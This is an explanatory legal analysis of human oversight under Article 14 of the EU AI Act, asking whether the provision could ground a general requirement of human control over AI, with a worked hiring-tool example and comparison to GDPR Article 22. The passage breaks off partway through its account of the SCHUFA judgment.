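# Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a precedent for a general requirement of human control

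## The AI Act and the question of a general rule of human control

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Article 14, on human oversight, requires roughly that people be able to understand, monitor, override and stop certain AI systems while those systems are in use. The question is whether this rule about particular products also supports a general requirement that humans keep control of AI, or whether its purpose and scope rule out that reading.

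### A product law with risk tiers

The Act follows the pattern of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer shows that a product meets a list of requirements (the "conformity assessment"), puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it across the Union. National authorities monitor the market and can order a product's withdrawal.

The Act's requirements depend on risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four tiers. The top tier consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring. The second tier, high-risk AI systems, must meet strict requirements. It includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components such as those in robot-assisted surgery. Systems in the third tier have transparency duties. For instance, a program that generates synthetic images must mark its output. The Act leaves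 the last tier, minimal or no risk, essentially unregulated. The Commission thinks most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III to the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Or it may be a product regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.

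The Act divides responsibility between two main parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If a company sells a CV-sorting tool to an employer, the company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the person the employer assigns to watch the tool is the overseer.

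The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems based on the risks they pose and these models based on their capabilities. Article 14 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so it applies to a general-purpose model only once someone builds the model into such a system.

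Article 2, as amended, excludes some activities from the Act (text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and AI solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Private, non-professional users do not have a deployer's duties.

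EU laws include recitals, numbered statements of the legislators' reasons that come before the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Much of the AI Act's most sweeping language about humans and machines is in its recitals.

### Where the law stands

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives earlier dates for other parts of the Act: February 2025 for the first bans, August 2025 for the duties for general-purpose models and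 August 2026 for the transparency rules.

The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. If a company's system conforms to a harmonized standard, the law presumes that it meets the matching requirement. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonized standard for the Act, on quality management, so companies still have no finished harmonized standard for human oversight.

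Even after 2027, the duty will not cover every high-risk system. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly. The EU legislators state in a recital that one unit is enough for this exemption, so a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy of a CV-sorting tool by then may keep selling the same model without new certification. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

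These changes left the wording of Article 14 intact. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, marks no amendment to it. Raposo (2026), who finds the high-risk rules excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concluded that the EU had mostly given itself more time. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* similarly finds that companies have longer to prepare but about as much to do.

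Article 14 does not yet apply, so no court has interpreted it as applicable law. The closest thing to a test so far is a pair of requests from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, which asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the Act, as a national court may do before deciding a case. The first request, C-806/24, arose from a telecoms company's claim against a customer for non-payment. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) lists among the Sofia court's 17 questions whether a consumer may demand human review of an automated decision, and whether a judge must carry out that review. The second, C-245/25, arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness had used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending.

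Both requests center on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) thought in May 2026 that neither request could succeed under Article 86 yet. The Sofia court's questions in the insurers' case include whether it may ask about provisions that do not apply yet. There is no case law on how Article 14 works, so arguments from it today have to rely on its text.

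### Three levels of control

"Humans must keep control of AI" can mean at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Decision-level control means that a person can decide or change the outcome of a single case. For example, a recruiter has it if they can shortlist an applicant the software rejected.

System-level control means that a person can monitor, correct or stop one AI system in one deployment. If the same software turns out to reject nearly every applicant over fifty, overturning rejections one at a time is not enough. Someone at the company has to be able to see the pattern and switch the tool off.

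Collective control means that humanity, through its institutions, keeps the power to direct or halt AI development and use as a whole. Governments would exercise it if they agreed to stop the training of models above some capability level and could enforce the agreement.

Control at one level does not ensure control at another. Every recruiter in Europe could have a working override button while employers, banks and ministries depended on AI so heavily that no parliament could order it all switched off. Conversely, a state with firm control over the AI industry might let machines decide millions of individual cases without human review. A legal rule that secures one of these kinds of control is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the law requires another.

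Human primacy is a separate idea that concerns the reason for control. It is the principle that humans should keep the final say over AI even where AI would decide better. If a diagnostic system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and its results get worse when doctors overrule it, someone who wants human oversight only because it prevents harm should start to doubt the override, whereas someone who believes in human primacy would keep it and accept the extra mistakes. One can hold or reject the principle at any of the three levels. For example, one can coherently accept an AI system's reading of an X-ray as final and still insist that humanity must be able to halt AI as a whole.

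### How a statute can be a precedent

Article 14 is legislation, so it cannot be a precedent in the ordinary legal sense of an earlier judgment that later courts follow. People who cite a statute as a precedent usually mean one of three other things, and what they must prove depends heavily on which one they mean.

Those who call Article 14 a precedent may mean that it is evidence of an unwritten principle. The EU Court of Justice recognizes general principles of EU law, which are unwritten norms of constitutional rank that it uses to interpret, review and supplement legislation. If a general principle of human control existed, courts could review other EU laws against it. Establishing such a principle would take much more support than one article about one tier of products. Still, at least one court has begun to use the vocabulary. In the insurers' case, the Sofia court asks about "the principle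 of human oversight/verification" and a "right to human oversight of important decisions", according to EU Law Radar's reproduction of the questions. It ties both to Article 86, which promises an explanation of a decision but does not mention oversight. The phrases are the referring court's own, and the Court of Justice has not adopted them.

Or they may mean that the statute is a basis for analogy. A judge facing a case that no rule covers extends the nearest rule because the reasons behind it apply equally well. The insurers' case also illustrates this reasoning. Annex III covers AI that a judicial authority uses, or that others use on its behalf, to research facts and law and apply the law to the facts. An expert witness is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the expert's software is not covered. But the recital behind that entry cites the risks of bias, error and opacity,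 and EU Law Radar finds it hard to see why those risks would depend on who runs the program when the output ends up in the same judgment. Strictly speaking, this is an argument for reading an existing category broadly. An analogy from Article 14 would have the same structure, but would first have to show that the law has a gap rather than a limit that the legislators chose.

The third possibility is that the statute serves as a drafting model. Legislators who want a rule on human control can copy or adapt Article 14 if they have the votes, without proving that the law already contains such a principle. The EU has already done this on a small scale, though only for another product safety rule. The 2026 amendment exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including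 Article 14. These additions are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Why the answer matters, and two answers

Some people fear that AI could displace humanity, with machines making the important decisions in the economy and government until no human institution could take those decisions back. For them, it matters in practice whether Article 14 reflects a general principle that humans must keep control of AI or is only a safety rule for systems such as hiring tools and surgical robots. If EU law already contains the principle, campaigners for wider rules can start from an accepted duty and argue about how far to extend it. Otherwise, they have to win the argument for the duty itself. People who wrongly believe that the law already guarantees human control may also stop asking for it. The Act excludes military AI and, on its face, a laboratory's testing of a powerful model before release, two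 of the areas where people with this fear would most want a rule.

One answer is that Article 14 applies a wider principle to the cases where legislators found it most urgent. Supporters of this view can point to recital 6, which says that AI should be a human-centric technology and "serve as a tool for people" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*). A tool, they would say, has a user who decides what to do with it. The European Commission's *Recital 8* adds that the Act supports a "European human-centric approach to AI" and protects the ethical principles that Parliament had asked for. *Il controllo umano sull'IA è sempre necessario?* (Manis, 2026) reports that researchers often treat human oversight as a basic safeguard outside the high-risk cases too, one that can vary in form and intensity but should not disappear. On this reading, the risk tiers settle how much oversight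 the law demands and from whom, while the principle holds for all AI.

The opposing view is that legislators limited the requirement deliberately. They could have written a general duty of human control, but they required oversight only for high-risk systems and left out the armed forces and pre-market research. Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it does not include human control for its own sake. The 2026 amendment fits this view rather well. It lets the Commission limit the requirement for AI in certain regulated products where other EU safety law protects people at least equally well, which treats oversight as a means that other safeguards can replace. The postponement is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators justified it by saying that standards and authorities were late, and they expressed no doubt about oversight.

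The Act's purpose clause does not settle the question, because it lists several aims without ranking them. The European Commission's *Article 1* names the functioning of the internal market, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation.

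## What Article 14 requires and of whom

Nearly everything in Article 14's five paragraphs is an instruction to the company that builds the AI system. Article 26 contains separate instructions for the organisation that uses it, such as an employer, bank or hospital. How general a principle the oversight duty can support depends partly on what each of them has to do.

### The five paragraphs

The basic duty, in paragraph 1, is to design and develop high-risk AI systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The paragraph does not mention providers, but Article 16 makes them responsible for this and the other requirements for high-risk systems. "Natural persons" means human beings as opposed to companies, so a second AI system that watches the first would not satisfy the duty by itself. The only design element the paragraph specifies is "appropriate human-machine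 interface tools", which are the screens, alerts and controls that let a person see what the system is doing and act on it.

Paragraph 2 states that the aim of oversight is to reduce risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If employers are likely to use a shortlisting aid to reject applicants automatically, the provider has to plan for that.

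Under paragraph 3, the provider can use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. It can build a measure into the system before sale, such as a warning next to an unreliable score. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person read a sample of the rejected applications. The provider chooses the measure in both cases.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that acts on its own in a dangerous setting therefore needs more oversight than one that makes suggestions in an office. This standard adjusts the measures but doesn't remove the duty in paragraph 1, so the provider of a modest tool can argue for simple oversight but not for none.

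The qualifier "when technically feasible" applies only to the measures that the provider builds into the system. A provider that cannot build in a particular control can still rely on measures for the deployer to take, and must still make effective oversight possible. Read literally, paragraph 1 means that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee by any means. Article 8 offers some relief by letting compliance take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The provider of a very opaque system would presumably argue that nobody yet knows how to make such systems easier to oversee, but it is unclear how far that argument would succeed.

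Paragraph 4 requires providers to deliver systems that give overseers five abilities. The Act's only example is a stop button, so the right-hand column is only illustrative.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a tool that ranks job applicants |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The screen flags a sudden rise in low scores |
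| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | A note beside each score gives its margin of error |
| Interpret the output correctly | The tool lists what raised or lowered a score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can move an applicant up the list, or hide the ranking and read the CVs |
| Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can pause the tool without losing any applications |

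The overseer must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which applies to the whole list, including the override and the stop button. The phrase could mean that the provider may adjust how far each ability goes, or may leave one out where it would be inappropriate. The first reading fits better with paragraph 1, because someone who can neither override nor stop a system can hardly oversee it effectively. But the wording does not exclude the second, and a provider might argue that an emergency stop would be inappropriate for a safety component that has to react within milliseconds.

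The word "enabled" sets a less obvious limit. The provider complies by supplying a system that lets people override it, and nothing in paragraph 4 obliges the overseer to override anything or even to look at each output. Similarly, the overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the provider does not have to show that aware overseers resist it.

Lawyers and engineers often distinguish between oversight with a human "in the loop", where no output takes effect unless a human acts, and oversight with a human "on the loop", where the system runs by default and a human can correct it. Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 14 allow either arrangement.

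Paragraph 5 covers only remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop. The Act's logging rules also require these systems' logs to identify the people who verified the match.

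The same paragraph exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule, but only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, yet the text does not specify that one person must still check the match when the exemption applies.

Article 26 fills some of that gap for police who search recorded footage. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output, and they generally need authorization from a judge or a comparable authority for targeted searches for suspects. Even so, paragraph 5 is awkward for anyone who reads Article 14 as the expression of a principle, because it makes the article's strictest demand for a human act subject to a test of proportionality.

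### What counts as effective

The Act does not define the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, though much depends on it. Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the AI Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she organizes the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment.

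The Act's provisions sort fairly easily under these headings, but unevenly. The powers to override and stop the system fall under authority. Comprehension covers the duties about understanding the system and interpreting its output, plus a whole article on the information that providers must supply. Only the interface tools in paragraph 1, the line about automation bias, and a reference to "necessary support" in Article 26 concern environment. The Act has no rule on how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour, or on what happens to an overseer whose corrections displease a manager.

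Fink's research on public authorities suggests that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the understanding or time to influence them. Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure. A recruiter who can override the system but has only fifteen seconds per applicant is in a similar position. It therefore seems sensible to treat the markers as cumulative, so that ample authority cannot make up for an unmanageable workload.

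Fink also says that "human in the loop" can mean different things, including an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can press stop. Fink distinguishes between roles that concern the output, the process and accountability, and argues that oversight works best when someone defines its goal in advance and gives people tasks they do well. People are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can give an affected person a hearing. Article 14 does not require anyone to choose among these roles, so a provider could meet its wording with a list of controls and no clear account of what the overseer is meant to achieve.

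### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the Act sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. No provider can create these conditions alone. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job candidates can include an override button, but only the employer can make it safe for a junior recruiter to override a ranking that the hiring manager likes.

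The deployer must also take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do, but a careful provider can use the instructions to add specific duties. If they tell the deployer to have someone read every tenth rejected application, Article 26 makes that reading compulsory. A provider concerned about sales has a reason to leave such duties out, because customers may prefer a tool that requires less work. The deployer remains free to organize its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight.

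Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. This duty to stop the system comes from Article 26, while Article 14 provides the ability to do so. Banks and other financial institutions under EU governance rules are partly exempt, because they satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

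Neither article places a duty on the overseer as such. The Act's obligations fall on businesses and public bodies, and on self-employed people who use such systems professionally. A recruiter who approves a bad ranking without checking it has therefore not personally broken the Act, but the employer may have if it assigned oversight to someone without the training or time to do it.

### How oversight fits with the other requirements

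The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, makes human oversight one of several connected requirements, starting with risk management under Article 9. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and deal with them in a set order. It must first remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, where appropriate, for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not say who makes this judgment, so it is initially up to the provider.

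Oversight is often one of those added controls, so a provider may be tempted to count the overseer as a reason why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the overseer then turns out to miss most errors, the oversight measure has failed and the risk assessment that relied on it was wrong too. Fink similarly warns that a human in the loop should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

The provider passes the results to the deployer in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs. They must also give the system's expected accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. An overseer who knows that a tool is less reliable for applicants with foreign degrees, for example, can check its outputs for those applicants more closely.

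High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, which makes it possible to check afterwards what happened. The logs must support monitoring and help identify risky situations, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Outside biometric identification, however, the Act does not expressly require logs to show who overrode which output, so an authority may find no record of whether an overseer ever disagreed with the system's output.

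A company that breaches its duties as a provider under Article 16 or as a deployer under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. The maximum for using a banned AI practice is €35 million or 7%. National authorities can also order corrections, and a provider that finds its own system in breach must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.

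### Does adding a human change the classification?

A company could try to avoid these duties by arguing that its tool is not high-risk because it only advises and a person takes every decision. This argument has some basis in Article 6(3), under which a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

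The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mostly rule out using human oversight to avoid high-risk classification. They say that classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. On this view, the Act requires human oversight once a system has been classified as high-risk.

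Under the draft, the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that a system is exempt from high-risk classification because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already finished. For example, software that drafts a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen is probably exempt. If the software works out the required qualifications itself, or compares CVs with its own description and recommends candidates, it is high-risk. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and in practice this includes most software that scores individuals from their personal data.

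One of the draft's examples is almost exactly the tool in the table above. It scores applicants and produces lists such as a "top 5", while recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The European Commission classifies it as high-risk because its rankings are still a primary input for the decision and could push women or disabled applicants down the list. Another example is a background-check tool for high-volume hiring. The process formally includes human review, but in practice the tool's output heavily influences who advances. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that employers should not assume that adding a human in the loop will change the outcome.

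This reading of the Act seems right, because if a promise of human review were enough to escape the high-risk class, the systems most in need of Article 14 could avoid it by claiming to have what it requires. Human override does count earlier, when the Commission considers adding a new use to Annex III. One of the criteria in Article 7 is how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. The possibility of human control can therefore be a reason to leave a whole category of AI outside the duty, which is in tension with the idea that the duty expresses a universal requirement.

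The guidelines are still a draft, and even a final version would not be legally binding. The European Commission notes in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, and no final version appears to be out as of early December. The draft covers only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, so it has yet to give its official view of what Article 14 demands in practice.

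### From the ranking tool to the recruiter

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter a ranked list. A supermarket chain buys it and receives 600 applications for 20 jobs. The tool is high-risk under the hiring entry in Annex III, whatever powers the recruiter has.

The duties begin long before the sale. During risk management, the software company finds that the tool gives low scores to people with career gaps, which affects mothers most. Retraining the model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. So the company builds a measure into the tool, which now labels every CV with a gap. It also gives the deployer a measure to carry out, by stating in the instructions that a recruiter must read those CVs in full, whatever the score. The company then states how accurate the tool is, sets up the logs, completes the conformity assessment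 (which for hiring tools it carries out itself) and affixes the CE mark.

The supermarket now has to find an overseer. It picks a recruiter who knows the job, trains them on the tool and tells the store managers that the recruiter may depart from the ranking. It gives the recruiter enough time to do the reading that the instructions require. It also has to tell the applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system on them.

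The recruiter opens a labeled CV at number 340, from an applicant who ran a shop for ten years and then spent three years at home with a child. The recruiter moves the applicant onto the shortlist, which is an override in the sense of paragraph 4. This changes one person's prospects but does not change the tool.

After a few weeks the recruiter has made the same correction thirty times and suspects that the label is not enough. They pause the tool, which they can do because of paragraph 4. Here "a safe state" means roughly that the applications are still there and someone can keep reading them by hand. The supermarket now has reason to think that the tool may threaten applicants' fundamental rights even when the recruiter follows the instructions, so the supermarket itself must suspend the tool and inform the software company and the authority.

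If the supermarket finds that the tool has already led to unlawful discrimination, this is probably a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The supermarket must then report it immediately, first to the software company. The software company must investigate the cause and, if the tool does not conform to the Act, correct it or take it out of use.

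This chain depends on everyone doing their part, and it can easily break without an obvious violation. If the software company had never noticed the problem and had written no reading rule, the recruiter could accept the top twenty names every time and never open another CV. It would be hard to show that anyone had broken Article 14, because the recruiter could always have overridden the ranking. An authority could still argue that the risk management was poor, or that a recruiter who never disagrees with the tool lacks the necessary training or support. But the Act sets no minimum number of reviews, or minimum time per application, for oversight to count as effective.

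Some employers will paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a specialist tool. If the chatbot's provider has clearly and consistently excluded such uses, an employer that sets it up to rank applicants may change the chatbot's intended purpose, and Article 25 then treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would have to meet the design duties in Article 14 for a product it did not build and cannot inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens.

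### The missing standard and the Spanish advice

Companies usually learn what a requirement like "effectively overseen" means in practice from technical standards. For a long time, the relevant draft was prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the draft's earlier scope as the trustworthiness framework, logging, transparency and human oversight. That scope has since changed, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026 under the title "Part 1: Logging".

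A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft is not a finished standard, and conformity with it creates no legal presumption that a system meets Article 14.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, developed from a pilot with companies. The guide still refers readers to prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but that standard is now about logging.

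AESIA's guide is stricter than the Act. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volumes, and does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. For the supermarket, this means no applicant would be rejected until the recruiter had confirmed it. Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require this, and paragraph 3 allows for different levels of autonomy in high-risk systems. AESIA also concedes that human intervention in every action is often impossible at high volumes, but does not really explain how this fits with its recommendation. In one of its examples, a doctor validates each dose proposed by a smart insulin pump before the patient refills the pump. Many automated pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each change.

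Other parts of the guide are easier to adopt. AESIA wants every high-risk system, whatever its level of autonomy, to have a way to deactivate it immediately and a plan for keeping the service running without the system. It also advises recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, which would fill the gap in the Act's logging rules and show whether a recruiter ever departs from the ranking.

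Its most practical idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider adds a function that generates deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it in testing and training to see whether overseers notice them. It must not be used in live operation, where someone could act on a deliberate error. The supermarket could include a few absurd rankings in a training session, with an experienced store manager near the bottom and someone with no relevant experience at the top, and count how many the recruiter catches. Article 14 does not require such a test, but it would give a deployer some evidence of whether its overseer can do the job.

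## Whether Article 14 controls single decisions or whole systems

In the supermarket example, the recruiter moves one applicant up the list and, some weeks later, pauses the whole tool. One objection to using Article 14 as a precedent is that the article is only about correcting single cases. On this view, legislators wanted to protect people from bad decisions, such as an unfair rejection or a false match, and such a rule has no bearing on whether humans must control AI.

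The objection depends on what the overseer controls. If the overseer controls only single decisions, Article 14 secures human control over those decisions but is not a precedent for control over whole systems.

### The wording on both sides

Some of Article 14's wording supports the view that it controls single decisions rather than whole systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", which describes a person looking at one case. The line on automation bias particularly concerns systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions they make themselves. The two-person check on biometric identification also applies to individual matches.

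Other phrases only make sense for a whole system. Under paragraph 1, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", which can last years. They must be able to monitor a system's operation for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a single rejection rarely looks like an anomaly until someone compares it with many others. The stop button halts the system and so prevents all its later outputs.

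The reading that Article 14 controls whole systems is stronger. Legislators introduced the two-person check with the words "in addition", so it supplements the ordinary oversight measures for one class of system and is weak evidence of what the article requires for the rest. Many high-risk systems also make no decisions about anyone. An AI safety component in a surgical robot may produce a continuous stream of signals, and dividing that stream into cases for a person to review would be artificial. The Act applies Article 14 to such products too, although the article would have little effect on them if it covered only single decisions.

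### Gates and switches

Because people use "human in the loop" for several different roles, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test. The test is, roughly, what happens if the person does nothing.

They compare a human in the loop to a gate, because no output takes effect without that person. A human on the loop is more like a switch, since the process runs by default but the person can change an output or the process itself.

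The two can look almost the same. On one influential scale of automation, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has. If the human falls asleep, the computer doesn't act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

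It follows that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if the person signs routinely, and that someone who watches a system and deliberately leaves it alone has no causal effect on the resulting output. That person's presence still matters because they would have caught a bad output.

Baum and Laux argue that legal oversight is the switch kind. They define a human overseer as someone with the systematic preparation and the practical means to watch a system consciously and step in when needed, with the aim of making its risks considerably smaller. Under this definition, an overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision, and a person who must approve each case but does so without thinking is in the loop without being an overseer.

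Baum and Laux propose a taxonomy and do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms, so their argument applies to Article 14 only as far as the wording supports it. The wording mostly does, because a person monitors, intervenes in or stops a process from outside it. The exception is the biometric check, in which two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators put this check in the article on human oversight, so treating the Act's concept of oversight as a little wider than Baum and Laux's seems simpler than arguing that the two people are doing something else.

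A person can have the power to intervene and still control only single decisions. A recruiter who has ten minutes to veto each automatic rejection, for example, is on the loop but doesn't control the system as a whole. The causal test shows that Article 14 generally requires no human act in each case, which removes one reason for thinking that the single case is its unit. The rest depends on what the overseer can act on, and paragraph 4 covers both the output and the system.

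One person can also be both a gate and a switch. In the supermarket, no applicant gets an interview until the recruiter picks them, so the recruiter is a gate for the shortlist and also watches the tool. Baum and Laux accept this arrangement but think it is risky, because someone who works inside a process may lose the distance they need to judge it. They suggest several layers of oversight, in which one person monitors decisions in real time, another reviews aggregate patterns, and a third checks compliance with legal and internal rules. The person who reviews patterns might never look at an individual application but would probably be the first to notice that the tool marks applicants down for career gaps.

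### When the overseer acts

Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop oversight by timing. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs daily or audits the system weekly, and changes its future behavior. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts and later revises them based on what it did. They would classify a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design rather than oversight.

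Their example is an autonomous vehicle. A human must confirm each lane change, so the human is in the loop for lane changes. The vehicle chooses its own route around traffic unless the human overrides it, so the human is on the loop for routing. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so nobody can oversee the braking synchronously. But a human who can adjust the braking's sensitivity, perhaps within a range fixed by law, has anticipatory oversight of it. The example has no asynchronous case, but one would be an engineer who reviews a month of emergency stops and then has the software retrained.

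Oversight can be synchronous even when it is delayed. If the supermarket holds all rejections until the recruiter reviews them on Friday, the oversight is synchronous because the recruiter can act before any applicant hears back.

According to Baum and Laux, only synchronous oversight can change an individual decision, while the other modes work on the process that produces decisions. This leaves a small gap, because Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, which none of the three modes describes very well. If the recruiter reinstates someone on Friday whom the tool rejected on Monday, that corrects a past decision but doesn't change the system's future behavior.

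Article 14 does not mention these modes, but the abilities it lists seem to require more than one of them. Stopping a system requires someone who can act while it runs, and detecting anomalies usually requires looking back over a series of results. When a safety component reacts within milliseconds, people may be able to influence it in time only by setting limits in advance. A realistic compliance plan would therefore combine the modes. Much of it would concern how the system behaves over months, and individual outputs would serve mainly as evidence of that behavior.

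### Article 22 of the GDPR

EU law does regulate single decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The accompanying recital gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

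The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the basic prohibition calls for a gate, and the exceptions call for a switch that the affected person can ask someone to use. Both concern a decision about one person. Article 22 does not require anyone to be able to turn the system off, and it does not apply to a surgical robot's safety component that makes no decisions about people based on their data.

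Baum and Laux think a good switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate Article 22 seems to demand, because a perfunctory click could satisfy Article 22's wording. This is a fair reading of the wording, but it reflects less accurately how authorities interpret it. Lecture slides by Zwenne (2022) quote the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account. Zwenne adds that the human involvement must not be merely symbolic.

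### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it even harder to escape Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

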